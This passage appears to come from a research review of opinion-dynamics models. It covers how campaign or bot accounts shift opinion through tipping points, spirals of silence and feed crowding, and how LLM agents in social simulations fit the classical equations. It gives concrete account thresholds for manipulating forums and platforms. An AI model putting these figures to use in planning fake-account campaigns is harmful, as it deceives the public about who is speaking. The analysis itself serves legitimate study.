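A simulated campaign may therefore fail in a bounded-confidence population because its strategy is poor, and a better strategy might succeed with the same number of accounts. Hegselmann and colleagues also proved that one strategic agent can always win all *n* voters within (2n + 1)/ε + 2 rounds, provided that the voters' starting opinions and the target are at least ε from both ends of the scale. For nine voters and ε = 0.2, that is 97 rounds. The agent has to know everyone's opinion and keep adapting, whereas under averaging a single committed agent eventually wins by repeating itself.

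Hegselmann and colleagues openly discuss whether such research helps manipulators. They argue that the strategic agent only states opinions in public, that a vaccination campaign faces the same problem as a disinformation campaign, and that the public needs to know what is possible because professional disinformation agencies already exist and are probably learning in secret. They accept that their agent is an opportunist to whom truth doesn't matter, although they suggest it could also pass for a perfect diplomat. One could restrict the agent to opinions close to its real one, but it would still have to work out the best campaign within that limit. The argument about public statements is weaker for a network of fake accounts, because these mislead people about who is speaking as well as through what they say.

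### When a stronger campaign persuades fewer people

A distant account can still influence moderates indirectly, through agents with opinions in between. But if a campaign pulls those agents too strongly, they can move too far from the moderates to influence them. For example, under the Hegselmann–Krause rule with ε = 0.2 and four ordinary agents at 0.3, 0.45, 0.6 and 0.75, campaign accounts fixed at 0.9 directly influence only the agent at 0.75.

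| Accounts at 0.9 | Final opinions | Average | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | all at 0.53 | 0.53 | 4 of 4 |
| One | all at 0.63 | 0.63 | 4 of 4 |
| Five | three at 0.47, one at 0.9 | 0.58 | 1 of 4 |

One account holds the top agent near 0.75 for several rounds, long enough for the others to move up and join it. Five accounts pull the top agent to 0.84 in the first round, out of range of the agent at 0.6. The other three agents then settle without it, at a lower opinion than they would have reached with no campaign. The larger campaign would lose a vote that its side would have won with no campaign. This can't happen under averaging, because extra accounts on one side never lower anyone's opinion.

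Keijzer and Mäs (2021), in *The strength of weak bots*, found a similar effect with a different rule, which they took from the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Each agent holds a belief on three questions, instead of a position on a scale, and there is no ε. Each question has three possible answers, such as three theories of where the coronavirus came from. When one agent sends another its belief on a question where they differ, the receiver adopts that belief with a probability equal to the share of beliefs the two already have in common. Two agents who agree on two of the three questions influence each other two times in three. Agents who agree on nothing never influence each other, which is the feature this rule shares with bounded confidence.

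They placed 144 agents in a ring, each linked to its 12 nearest neighbors, and added one bot whose beliefs never changed. One of its beliefs was new to the population, so they could trace how far it spread. They varied the share of agents linked to the bot and the share of all messages that came from it, both from 5 to 95 percent, and ran each of the 100 combinations 25 times until nothing could change. A "weak" bot in this study has few contacts and posts rarely, but its individual messages are no less persuasive.

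The weaker bots spread the new belief further. According to the best-fitting curve, it reached about 94 percent of the population when both shares were 5 percent and about 56 percent when both were 95 percent. A strong bot's contacts quickly adopt all its beliefs, which leaves them with nothing in common with their friends and unable to persuade them. A weak bot's contacts change slowly, so they still share some beliefs with their friends. Very active bots also did worse among their own contacts. When the bot was linked to 95 percent of agents, raising its activity cut adoption among those agents from 84 to 55 percent. Keijzer and Mäs suggest that people drop a new belief if none of their friends share it.

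The effect held under several changes, including other network shapes, one-way links and messages sent to all contacts at once. The main exception was that a bot linked only to the least connected twelfth of agents did better when it was more active.

Even the weakest bot in the main experiment, though, sent one message in 20, more than seven times as many as an ordinary agent. The runs also had no time limit, which favors slow persuasion, so a campaign with an election date might still do better with a more active bot. Keijzer and Mäs call the effect "a largely untested hypothesis".

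### What evidence on people could decide

To choose between these rules and averaging, researchers would need to show people messages at randomly assigned distances from their own opinions and measure how far those opinions move. Under averaging, the movement keeps growing with distance, while under bounded confidence it grows until the distance reaches ε and then drops to zero. If distant messages repel people, the movement becomes negative, meaning opinions shift away from the message, and the account at 0.9 in the first example would drive the nine agents below 0.3.

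The experiments so far don't clearly favor any of the three. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (2013), 59 people answered general knowledge questions, saw another participant's answer and how sure that person was, and could then revise their own. *Person-to-person opinion dynamics* (2022) notes that one could estimate ε from these data, but that the pattern is more complicated than a single cut-off, because people's reactions also depended on how confident both participants were. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review by physicists, describes other results that conflict with bounded confidence and one study that supports it, in which people's opinions moved closer to those of peers they felt close to. The review also reports that experiments have found no reliable sign of repulsion from either distant opinions or disliked sources. Polarization alone wouldn't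 prove repulsion, since an experiment by Mäs and Flache showed that exchanging arguments can explain polarization without it.

Estimating a fact also differs from holding a political view, because people may accept a stranger's figure for the length of a river and still ignore the same stranger's opinion on immigration.

Even if ε exists, it will be hard to measure precisely enough. Hegselmann and Krause's runs produced two camps when ε was 0.15 and consensus when it was 0.25, a difference of 10 points on a 100-point questionnaire. If ε varies from person to person, the average response will fall off gradually with distance even though each individual has a sharp cut-off, so researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly. They would also need to distinguish people who ignored a message from people who never saw it. On a real platform, people choose whom to follow and the ranking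 system favors familiar views, which could produce the same clusters even among users who would average everything they read.

Testing Keijzer and Mäs's prediction would require a different experiment, one that varies how often an account posts and measures the opinions of both its contacts and their friends. Measuring only the people who see the messages would miss most of the effect. If people average the opinions they encounter, more posting should move both groups further, whereas Keijzer and Mäs predict that beyond some point it should move them less.

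## Tipping points, silence and limited attention

The best-known percentages about committed minorities come from models in which agents choose between two options instead of moving along a scale. In the most famous result, a committed 10 percent can win over everyone else. Whether a two-option model has a tipping point depends on how its agents respond to repeated exposure to the other side.

### Copying one voice at a time

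In the *voter model*, an ordinary agent picks a neighbor at random and adopts that neighbor's opinion. If 30 percent of its neighbors say yes, it has a 30 percent chance of saying yes next, so on average the population behaves as it does under DeGroot averaging. An unopposed campaign always wins eventually, and its share of the population only affects how long this takes. Vega-Oliveros, Grande and colleagues (2022) found in *Bi-layer voter model* that this remains true when some agents are "intolerant" and copy a different opinion only with probability γ. If the share of bots is much smaller than γ, doubling the bots halves the time they need. If γ is much smaller than the share of bots, the time depends on γ, and adding bots hardly shortens it.

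With committed agents on both sides, the average again settles at p/(p + q), but the actual split keeps fluctuating around it because agents copy at random. Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, calculated the size of these fluctuations when any agent can copy any other. If each side has *Z* committed agents, the typical distance from an even split shrinks in proportion to 1/√Z and doesn't depend on the size of the population. With one committed agent on each side, every split is equally likely. With 50 on each side, the share saying yes is between about 45 and 55 percent two-thirds of the time.

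A larger population averages out more of the random copying, but it also dilutes the committed agents, so opinion has longer to drift before they pull it back. These two effects cancel, but the share of committed agents still determines how fast they pull opinion back. A hundred committed agents return a population of ten thousand toward balance in about 100 rounds, but need about 100,000 rounds with ten million. A handful of accounts could therefore prevent a lasting consensus in a huge network, but their effect would be too slow to notice on any realistic timescale.

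Committed agents can also defend a population against outside pressure. *The Effect of Exogenous Inputs and Defiant Agents on Opinion Dynamics* (Fotouhi and Rabbat, 2012) models a network in which mass media push everyone toward one option while a stubborn group holds out for the other. The network never reaches consensus, and the stubborn group can win a majority if it is large enough.

### Where the 10 percent comes from

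A threshold can appear once a single voice is no longer enough. Suppose an agent asks two random people and switches only if both disagree with it. Let *b* be the share of all agents who hold the old opinion and *p* the campaign share. The old opinion holds steady when as many agents leave it as return to it:

b·(1 − b)² = (1 − b − p)·b²

Apart from b = 0, this simplifies to 2b² − (3 − p)b + 1 = 0, which has a solution only if p is at most about 17 percent. Above that share, the old opinion cannot hold steady at any level above zero, so it disappears.

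This rule is one case of the *nonlinear voter model*, in which the chance of switching depends on the share of disagreeing neighbors raised to a power *q*. Here *q* is 2, and in the ordinary voter model it is 1. *Breaking coexistence* (2025) shows that a campaign without opposition has a critical share only if *q* is greater than 1. If *q* is 1, a campaign of any size wins. If *q* is less than 1, the old opinion persists alongside the new one however large the campaign is.

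The well-known 10 percent figure comes from a different rule, the *naming game*, which researchers first used to study how agents come to agree on a word. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) uses a version with two opinions, A and B. Each agent has a list containing A, B or both. In each step, a random speaker picks an opinion from its list and says it to a random neighbor. If the opinion isn't on the neighbor's list, the neighbor adds it. If it's already there, both agents keep only that opinion. An agent with only B must therefore hear A twice to convert, and it goes back to B if it hears B in between.

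Committed agents always say A and never change their lists, and everyone else starts with only B. In a very large network where everyone can meet everyone, only the shares of each type matter. Let n_A, n_B and n_AB be the shares of all agents who are ordinary and have only A, only B or both. They change as follows:

dn_A/dt = −n_A·n_B + n_AB² + n_AB·n_A + (3/2)·p·n_AB

dn_B/dt = −n_A·n_B + n_AB² + n_AB·n_B − p·n_B

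The first three terms in each line describe encounters among ordinary agents, which work the same way for A and B. The last term in each line describes the campaign's effect. Committed agents turn holders of B into waverers at the rate p·n_B, and waverers into holders of A at the rate (3/2)·p·n_AB. The factor is 3/2 because a waverer can convert in two ways, by hearing A from a committed agent or by happening to say A to one.

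To find where opinion settles, set both lines to zero. Let *z* be the share of all agents who still have B on their lists, so z = n_B + n_AB. The second equation then reduces to n_B = z², and substituting this into the first leaves either z = 0, which is complete victory for the campaign, or

z³ − (2 − p/2)·z + 1 + p/2 = 0

For a small campaign, this equation has two usable solutions. At one, most agents still hold B, and the population returns there after small disturbances. The other is unstable, so a small push sends the population either back to B or on to A.

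| Campaign share | Agents with only B, stable state | Agents with only B, unstable balance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 38% |
| 5% | 89% | 45% |
| 9% | 74% | 57% |
| 9.79% | 65% | 65% |
| 10% | 0% | none |

As the campaign grows, the two solutions move closer together, and at 9.79 percent they merge. Beyond that point, the population always moves to A. The drop in B is abrupt because about 65 percent of all agents still have only B just before it happens. A campaign at 9 percent would therefore look like a failure in any survey, although it needs less than one more percentage point to succeed.

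The threshold also changes how long consensus takes. In a finite network, even a campaign below the threshold eventually wins, because a long enough run of chance encounters in its favor will push the population past the unstable balance. But Xie and colleagues found that the average wait grows exponentially with the number of agents, so doubling the network roughly squares the wait. Above the threshold, the time grows only with the logarithm of the network's size, so a network ten times as large needs only a fixed number of extra rounds.

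Because the threshold is a share, the number of accounts a campaign needs grows with the size of its target. It would need about 217 committed accounts to exceed 9.79 percent in a forum with 2,000 ordinary members, and about 11 million on a platform with 100 million. If the model is right, small communities are much easier targets than whole countries.

Xie and colleagues say the model suits opinions that people can change easily. They also mention the American civil rights movement, which began soon after African Americans passed 10 percent of the population. The comparison is loose because that 10 percent includes all African Americans, not just committed campaigners, and because the movement had many committed opponents, while the model has none. *Opinion Dynamics* describes models with committed agents, called zealots, on both sides. In these models, the larger group of zealots wins over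 most ordinary agents only above a critical density of zealots. Below that density, either opinion can dominate.

### What moves the threshold

The 9.79 percent figure assumes that everyone can meet everyone. In *Analytic Treatment of Tipping Points for Social Consensus in Large Random Networks*, Zhang, Lim and Szymanski (2012) used random networks instead and found that the threshold fell to 5 percent when agents had four neighbors on average. In sparse networks, neighbors tend to share an opinion, so agreement forms in blocks, with waverers only at the edges. But Xie and colleagues found that, above the threshold, random networks took longer to reach consensus than fully connected ones.

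Memory has a larger effect. Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, analyzed a model in which each agent remembers the last *M* opinions it heard and says whichever is more common among them. An *opinion response function*, Φ(r), is the probability that an ordinary agent says A when a share *r* of what it hears is A. Committed agents always say A, so at equilibrium

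r = p + (1 − p)·Φ(r)

With a memory of one, agents repeat the last thing they heard, so Φ(r) = r. The only solution is r = 1, which means the campaign always wins, as in the voter model. With a memory of three, an agent needs at least two A's to say A, so Φ(r) = 3r² − 2r³. An agent that hears A 25 percent of the time says it only about 16 percent of the time. The committed agents have to make up the difference, and they can do so at every level of r only if they exceed one-ninth of the population, or about 11 percent.

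| Opinions remembered | Campaign share needed |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | any share above zero |
| 3 or 4 | 11% |
| 5 or 6 | 17% |
| 9 or 10 | 22% |
| 25 | 31% |
| no limit | approaches 50% |

Agents with longer memories get a more reliable picture of what most people say, so they are less likely to mistake a minority for a majority. Even-numbered memories add nothing because Wyse and Foxall have agents choose at random which opinion to voice when there is a tie, and they proved that this cancels the effect of the extra memory.

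The way a model treats ties can affect whether it has a threshold. In the standard model with a memory of two, an agent that has heard B and then A drops the older B when it hears another opinion, so if the next opinion is B, it is still undecided. Wyse and Foxall also tried a version in which undecided agents adopt whatever they hear next. This small change created a threshold between 7 and 8 percent where there had been none. They conclude from the similar results of several models that the size of the minority matters most and the way agents interact has little effect, but their own comparison of these two versions is evidence against this.

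In all these models, committed agents either meet everyone or stay in one place. Shymanski, Springer and Sen let them move by swapping places with a neighbor in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026). Ordinary agents moved only when swapped, and adopted whichever option had been more common around them, counting both the present and a remembered period. The team tested 432 combinations of movement, memory, network type, network size and running time, running each 50 times. They measured what share of agents had to be committed for half of all agents, including the committed ones, to end up with the new option.

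Without movement, the campaign needed about 25 percent of the population to be committed agents, similar to the share found in experiments with people. Populations of LLM agents also show tipping. In the model, even slight movement cut the required share to about a tenth. The starting positions probably explain some of this difference. The committed agents began evenly spread across the network, so they rarely surrounded anyone unless they moved. A campaign that placed its accounts in clusters might need fewer even without movement. Movement is also easier in the model than on a platform, because the agents next to a newly arrived account have to listen to it.

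Memory raised the threshold here too, but longer runs lowered it. When committed agents moved often, a campaign needed about the same share in a 200-step run against agents without memory as in a 5,000-step run against agents with a memory of ten. In many settings, the new option always took over if the run was long enough. Shymanski and colleagues therefore modeled how long full adoption took, using more than 350,000 runs, and found that doubling the campaign's share cut that time to roughly a third.

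The threshold measured in a simulation therefore depends partly on how long the simulation runs. The small networks in this study, with at most 1,600 agents, make late victories by chance more likely. Wyse and Foxall saw the same problem in their own simulations. With too few agents, the population tipped below the calculated threshold, and with too few steps, it failed to tip above it.

### Falling silent

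A campaign may not need to convert anyone if it can make its opponents stop posting. According to the *spiral of silence*, a theory by the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, people who think their view is unpopular keep it to themselves. This makes the view look even less popular, so more of the people who hold it fall silent.

A hypothetical forum shows how quickly this can happen. Half of its 1,000 members favor a proposal and half oppose it. Members post only if enough of the visible accounts agree with them, and the required share is spread evenly across members from 30 to 50 percent. With no campaign, each side sees 50 percent agreement and everyone keeps posting. Then 40 bots, about 4 percent of all accounts, begin posting in favor. Opponents now make up 48 percent of the visible accounts, so the 48 most cautious opponents stop posting. This lowers the opponents' share further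 and more of them stop, so the number still posting falls from 500 to 452, then to 389, 297, 137 and finally zero, although no one has changed their mind.

The outcome depends on the even starting split. A single bot would also silence the opponents, though more slowly, because nothing in this forum restores the balance once it has shifted. But if 540 members oppose the proposal and 460 favor it, the supporters fall silent instead, even with the 40 bots.

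Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019), in *Are social bots a real threat?*, modeled this process using evidence on how individuals behave. They found that in a highly polarized setting, bots making up as little as 2 to 4 percent of the network can be enough to tip the opinion climate in two out of three cases, depending on where the bots are in the network and how densely connected it is.

The result concerns the visible climate of opinion, so it doesn't mean that 2 to 4 percent of accounts can persuade a population. Individual behavior in the model also produces a consensus, so the camp the bots support could sometimes win without them. If two equally strong camps would each have won half the time without bots, a win rate of two out of three means the bots changed the winner in only about one case in six. That would still be a large effect for so few accounts, but it requires a public debate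 that could have gone either way.

People also have friends and family whose views they know. Wang (2014), in *Bringing Reference Groups Back*, added such groups to a spiral-of-silence model and found that the spiral was no longer guaranteed. Whether it lasted depended on the size of the groups and on how strong the mass media were relative to them. Bots may therefore silence strangers on a forum more easily than people who also talk to each other elsewhere.

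### Crowded feeds

A campaign can also crowd out other people's posts. *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) models this with 10,000 human accounts and 1,000 bots. Each human follows about three other humans, and follows any given bot with probability γ. A feed holds the 15 most recent posts from the accounts its owner follows. On its turn, an account writes a new post 75 percent of the time and otherwise reposts one from its feed, and it is more likely to choose a more appealing post. The appeal of a human post equals its quality. Bot posts have zero quality, but on average they are at least as appealing as human posts.

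The average quality of the posts in human feeds fell abruptly when γ passed about 1 percent. Above that level, making the bots' posts more appealing made little difference, because once bots' posts fill most of a 15-post feed, they have few other posts left to displace.

This 1 percent means that each bot has about 100 human followers, and that an average human follows ten bots and only three humans. More than three-quarters of the accounts that person follows are bots, so it is not surprising that quality collapses. The 1 percent is different from the bots' share of accounts, which is fixed at about 9 percent, and from the share of humans who follow any bot, which is almost everyone. With 100 bots instead of 1,000, the same γ would give each human only one bot to follow, and the threshold would presumably be much higher.

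Lou and colleagues also had the bots target humans with many followers. This did slightly more damage than choosing followers at random when γ was below 1 percent, but less when γ was above 1 percent. The low-quality posts piled up in the feeds of popular accounts, which were already full of them, so many other users were less affected.

The team showed that the model can reproduce some patterns seen on Twitter and Facebook, such as low-quality articles spreading as widely as good ones. This is limited evidence for the model, because they could adjust both γ and the bots' appeal, and other explanations could fit the same patterns. The same research group had earlier tried to explain the wide spread of low-quality articles by information overload alone, but it retracted that paper after finding an error. Truong, Lou and colleagues later ran a model of this kind on an empirical network in *Quantifying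 the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (2024).

The agents in the 2019 model have no opinions, so it can't show whether polluted feeds persuade anyone. In that model, more reach always pollutes more feeds. But in Keijzer and Mäs's model, which does track beliefs, bots with more contacts spread their new belief less widely.

### What each percentage measures

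These figures count different things, and what happens at the threshold also differs, though they often appear together as estimates of how many accounts it takes to manipulate a network.

| Model | Figure | What it is a percentage of | What happens there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 10% | all agents, everyone connected | all ordinary agents convert quickly |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5% | all agents, four neighbors on average | all ordinary agents convert quickly |
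| Wyse and Foxall | 0 to 50%, depending on memory | all agents, everyone connected | all ordinary agents convert |
| Shymanski and colleagues | 25% without movement, about a tenth of that with it | all agents | half of all agents have the new option by the deadline |
| Ross and colleagues | 2 to 4% | all accounts in the network | the visible climate tips in two of three cases |
| Lou and colleagues | 1% | humans who follow a given bot | the quality of posts in feeds collapses |

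The 10 percent figure from 2011 and the 2 to 4 percent figure from 2019 could both be true of the same population, so the decline doesn't mean that manipulation is easier than researchers had thought. In the naming game, a 4 percent campaign leaves about 95 percent of ordinary agents with only their original opinion. If those agents also hid unpopular views, the same campaign might make that opinion disappear from public discussion. The original opinion would then win a referendum by secret ballot, though journalists reading the forum would expect it to lose.

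Even figures for the same outcome depend on assumptions that no one has measured on a real platform. In Wyse and Foxall's model, increasing the memory from 3 opinions to 25 raises the threshold from 11 to 31 percent, but nobody knows how many posts a user effectively remembers when forming a view, or whether users count them at all. The voter model gives no threshold when a campaign is unopposed. When there is opposition, the number of committed agents, rather than their share, limits how far opinion fluctuates. To choose among these rules, researchers would need to measure how a person's chance of switching rises with the share of opposing views they hear. A proportional rise would mean there is no tipping point, while an S-shaped curve would imply one whose position depends on the curve's exact shape.

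## How LLM social simulations work and whether their agents follow the classical equations

Researchers can easily measure how an LLM agent's opinion responds to successive messages, which is hard to do with a person. They can show the agent any message, ask for its opinion before and after, and repeat the test thousands of times. If the answers followed the DeGroot or Friedkin–Johnsen rule, the formulas for a campaign's effect would also hold in LLM simulations. Several teams have tested this and mostly find that LLM agents average the opinions they receive to some extent, but that the model's own leaning on a topic often influences their final opinions more.

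### One round of a simulation

*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple design that later studies have adapted. Each of the ten agents has a *persona*, a short text giving its name, age, gender, ethnicity, education, occupation, political leaning and initial opinion. The same language model plays every agent. The model retains nothing between requests, so the program includes in each request the agent's persona and a *memory* of what that agent has written and read.

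In each step, the program picks two agents at random. The first writes a tweet about the topic, and the second reads it and describes its reaction. A separate language model turns that description into a score from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The program then updates both agents' memories.

An agent's memory can be a full list of past events or a short summary that the model keeps rewriting. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) keeps only the last four interactions, so a campaign message soon disappears from memory unless someone repeats it. Memory length may matter a lot here, as it did for tipping points in the rule-based models.

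Designs also differ in what an agent sees and can do. Chuang and colleagues show it one tweet from a random agent. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026), it sees a few earlier posts from the accounts it follows. Simulations of whole platforms add a ranked feed and let the model choose an action, such as replying, reposting or doing nothing. In the smaller designs, the program picks who speaks and the chosen agent has to post, so these simulations can't produce a spiral of silence.

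### Reported and calculated opinions

The round ends with a new opinion, which researchers get in one of two ways. Chuang and colleagues let the language model decide and only convert its answer into a number. Grisold and Schneider also let the model decide, but ask each agent directly for a rating on a five-point scale and a brief explanation. Probine and colleagues instead score the agents' posts, which measures what agents say in public and could miss a different answer in private.

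The alternative is to calculate the new opinion with a written formula. Reji (2026), in *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion*, simulated how 100 Irish social media users might react to an anti-immigration march in Dublin. A small language model writes each agent's daily post from its persona, its recent posts and the news, and then scores every post from −1 (for immigration) to 1 (against). The agent's new attitude is

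new attitude = I·(old attitude) + (1 − I)·(0.4·own post + 0.3·peer pull + 0.3·beliefs)

The inertia *I* is between 0.5 and 1, and is lower for more open-minded agents. The peer pull is proportional to the gap between the agent's attitude and its neighbors' average post. The last term combines four beliefs about immigration, some of which change with the news.

Under this rule, an agent drifts toward neutral even when its post, neighbors and beliefs all match its attitude, by 7.5 percent a day if its openness is 0.5. This happens because the peer pull is a difference between opinions, so it is zero when an agent agrees with its neighbors. Anyone can find this quirk by inspecting the rule, but finding a similar one in an LLM's reported opinions would take a great many test runs.

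The language model's leanings can still affect opinions when a formula updates them, because in Reji's design the agent's own post has the largest weight after inertia. But the formula fixes in advance how opinions respond to posts, as IO Factory's rule does. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) also lets the researcher set the update separately for each agent. Whether LLM agents follow the classical equations is therefore an open question only when the agents report their own opinions.

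### The pull of the model's own opinion

In the first clear departure from the equations, agents drifted toward accurate opinions. Chuang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 agents discuss 15 topics with known answers. The starting opinions were spread evenly across the scale, so averaging would have left the mean near zero. After 100 steps, the mean was −1.33 when the agents discussed false claims and 0.52 when they discussed true ones. In one run, all ten agents began firmly believing that global warming is a hoax, and they still ended at about −1.3.

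Agents that never interacted also moved toward the truth when asked repeatedly, which means that much of this shift was not persuasion. Prompting agents to dismiss anything that contradicted their beliefs preserved more disagreement, raising the standard deviation of final opinions on false claims from 0.60 to 1.24.

Later studies found a similar pull on topics without a correct answer. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, ran networks of 20 agents for 80 rounds on subjects such as Bitcoin and veganism. Their prompts told each agent how much weight to give itself and its neighbors, which allowed a direct comparison with the DeGroot model. That model predicts that disagreement halves every

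ln 2 / (−ln μ) rounds,

where μ is the size of the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of trust weights, a measure of how slowly opinions mix. At μ = 0.9, disagreement should halve in about 6.6 rounds. The simulations closely matched the predicted speeds. But when Yazici and colleagues used the model to predict whether agents would end up for, neutral or against, it was right 32 percent of the time, no better than guessing. The agents leaned against Bitcoin and in favor of veganism, largely regardless of where they started.

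Probine and colleagues measured this pull by adding a term to the Friedkin–Johnsen model:

next opinion = s·(own current opinion) + N·(neighbors' average) + a·(initial opinion) + k·b

Here *b* is the opinion that a given language model favors on a given topic, and the four weights add up to 1. The team simulated groups of 30 agents discussing climate change, vaccines or gun control, fitted the weights, and then predicted how new discussions would go. Including *b* reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88 percent. Its weight, *k*, was between 0.17 and 0.37, while the weight on initial opinions never exceeded 0.04, even though the prompts repeated those opinions throughout the discussion. Including *b* didn't help in every case, and *b* may partly reflect the scoring method, since scoring every post slightly too favorably would produce a similar effect.

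Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in pairs of agents. In most of the six LLMs they tested, the model's own view was the strongest influence, followed by the other agent's arguments. Some models also tended to agree with statements regardless of their content. Opinions changed mostly in the first one or two exchanges, whereas the weights in the classical equations stay constant. If this also holds in larger groups, agents who have already discussed a topic will be much harder for a campaign to persuade.

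Comparing against a matched baseline removes the drift from the measured mean shift but not the resistance that comes with the drift, because agents that keep returning to *b* will also return there after hearing the campaign.

### Six language models under one protocol

In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (November 2026), Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte tested how much a simulation's results depend on the choice of language model. They ran the same discussion with six LLMs, one at a time. Ten agents with one-sentence personas and a wide range of opinions discussed government subsidies for electric vehicles for 20 rounds. In each round, every agent read what all the others had written in the previous round, wrote a new statement, and answered six questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

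Scores ran from −1 to 1. Three questions were worded in favor of subsidies and three against, so an agent that agreed with everything would score zero. A control run used the same personas and questions but no discussion. The team fit several classical models only after collecting the answers, then chose the best one with a standard criterion that penalizes extra parameters.

The standard deviation of opinions was 0.47 at the start. The table shows where it ended.

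| Language model | Final spread without discussion | Final spread with discussion | Best-fitting model of the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | undecided |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 0.28 | 0.12 | Friedkin–Johnsen |
| claude-opus-5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | Friedkin–Johnsen |
| gemini-3.7-flash | 0.35 | 0.21 | pull toward one shared opinion |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | Friedkin–Johnsen |
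| claude-sonnet-5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | pull toward the extremes |

With discussion, the final spread ranged from 0.08 to 0.36 when only the LLM was changed. A researcher using only claude-sonnet-4-5 would report near-consensus, while one using only claude-sonnet-5 would report lasting disagreement.

The control also shows why a good fit can mislead. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, which attributes convergence to social influence, clearly fit claude-opus-5 best. But these agents converged just as much when they heard from no other agents, so the fall in disagreement is not evidence that they persuaded one another, though discussion may still have affected which opinion they converged on.

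The result changed when Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues gave the agents strongly partisan personas, five on each side. The researchers call these personas "committed", but the agents were ordinary ones that could change their minds. Without discussion, every agent stayed on its original side in all five LLMs tested this way. With discussion, all gpt-4.1 and gemini-3.7-flash agents still stayed on their side, but only 60 percent of claude-opus-5 agents did. Another 20 percent crossed the midpoint, so the remaining 20 percent presumably ended exactly on it. Peers evidently moved the claude-opus-5 agents, mostly toward the middle. The researchers call this loss of an assigned opinion under discussion *alignment drift*.

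In another variant, agents read everyone's statements and then chose whom to listen to. Agents run on gpt-4.1 preferred peers with similar opinions, which kept the final spread at 0.44 instead of 0.34. Agents run on gpt-5.6-sol showed no such preference. Something like bounded confidence can therefore emerge in an LLM population without a programmed limit ε, but only with some models.

The differences between LLMs partly carried over to a second topic, the four-day work week. The LLMs ranked similarly by spread, but the spread for gpt-4.1 fell from 0.34 to 0.21, and the best-fitting equation changed for claude-sonnet-5 and gemini-3.7-flash. Each result comes from three to five runs, so the broad differences between LLMs are more reliable than the findings about which equation fits each one best.

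### How well the classical equations fit

The results most favorable to the classical models come from a topic on which a language model has no opinion. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five agents discuss what kind of person "Noah" is, without saying who Noah was. Each agent started with a different attitude, from strongly positive to strongly negative. After 20 rounds, the team scored the emotional tone of every message and fitted the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models.

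DeepSeek V3 followed the DeGroot model almost perfectly, while Mistral Large had the worst fit to both the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models. Average susceptibility (λ) ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4o mini to 0.98 for Mistral Large. However, He and colleagues built anchoring into the Friedkin–Johnsen runs by keeping each agent's initial message in its prompt throughout. The fit was also quite flexible, since it estimated five parameters per agent from 19 updates.

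Predicting new discussions is a harder test than fitting past ones. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), Pokharel and Dantu had groups of three agents diagnose diseases from lists of symptoms. Their model gives each agent a hidden opinion, much like Probine and colleagues' *b*. It fitted past discussions better than the classical models for all three LLMs, as expected of a model with more parameters. For new discussions, it explained 44 percent of the variation in opinion changes with Llama-3.1-70B, compared with about 5 percent for the classical models. With gpt-oss-20b, it did worse than predicting the average change every time.

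Pokharel and Dantu conclude that gpt-oss-20b essentially follows the classical rules. Those rules did better than the alternative but explained only about 13 percent of the variation in the model's new discussions. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) also reports that the Friedkin–Johnsen model describes LLM discussions better than it predicts later rounds, and that the fit varies between model families. The equations can also get the overall trend right but the pace wrong. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), the equation predicted a gradual move toward neutrality on nuclear energy, while the LLM agents shifted abruptly.

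Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested the averaging rule one exchange at a time. Eight small models each estimated how likely a claim was to be true, received another agent's estimate, and gave a new one. An average must lie between the two estimates, but 22 to 68 percent of the new answers, depending on the model, did not. Most of these violations are consistent with averaging plus a pull toward a hidden opinion of the model's own. When Dhayalkar counted only answers that also went against the direction the model's estimate drifted without a peer, the figure fell to between 4 and 13 percent for all but the smallest model. Some agents therefore did overshoot the other agent's estimate or move away from it.

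Dhayalkar then used the measured responses to simulate 10,000 agents on 27 networks. The networks' connectivity explained almost none of the variation in final average opinion. This is compatible with Yazici and colleagues' finding that connections affect how fast agents agree. But it suggests that careful placement of accounts, which mattered so much in the averaging models, may have little effect on the final average opinion of such agents. However, Dhayalkar's networks had no separate communities with different opinions, where placement would matter most.

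### The same campaign with different language models

The fitted weights make it possible to estimate how the choice of LLM would change a campaign's effect. Let *N* be the weight an agent gives to others, and *F* the total weight it gives to fixed opinions, meaning its own initial opinion and any opinion the model favors. In the network where everyone hears everyone, a campaign with share *p* moves ordinary agents this fraction of the way from where they would otherwise have settled to the campaign's position:

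N·p / (N·p + F)

If agents put no weight on their own current opinions, this is the earlier Friedkin–Johnsen result. That weight matters here because an agent with more of it listens less to others in each round, so the campaign influences it less while the pull back stays constant.

| Study and topic | Language model | N | F | Effect of a 5% campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, "Noah" | GPT-4o mini | 0.60 | 0.18 | 15% of the way |
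| | DeepSeek V3 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 22% |
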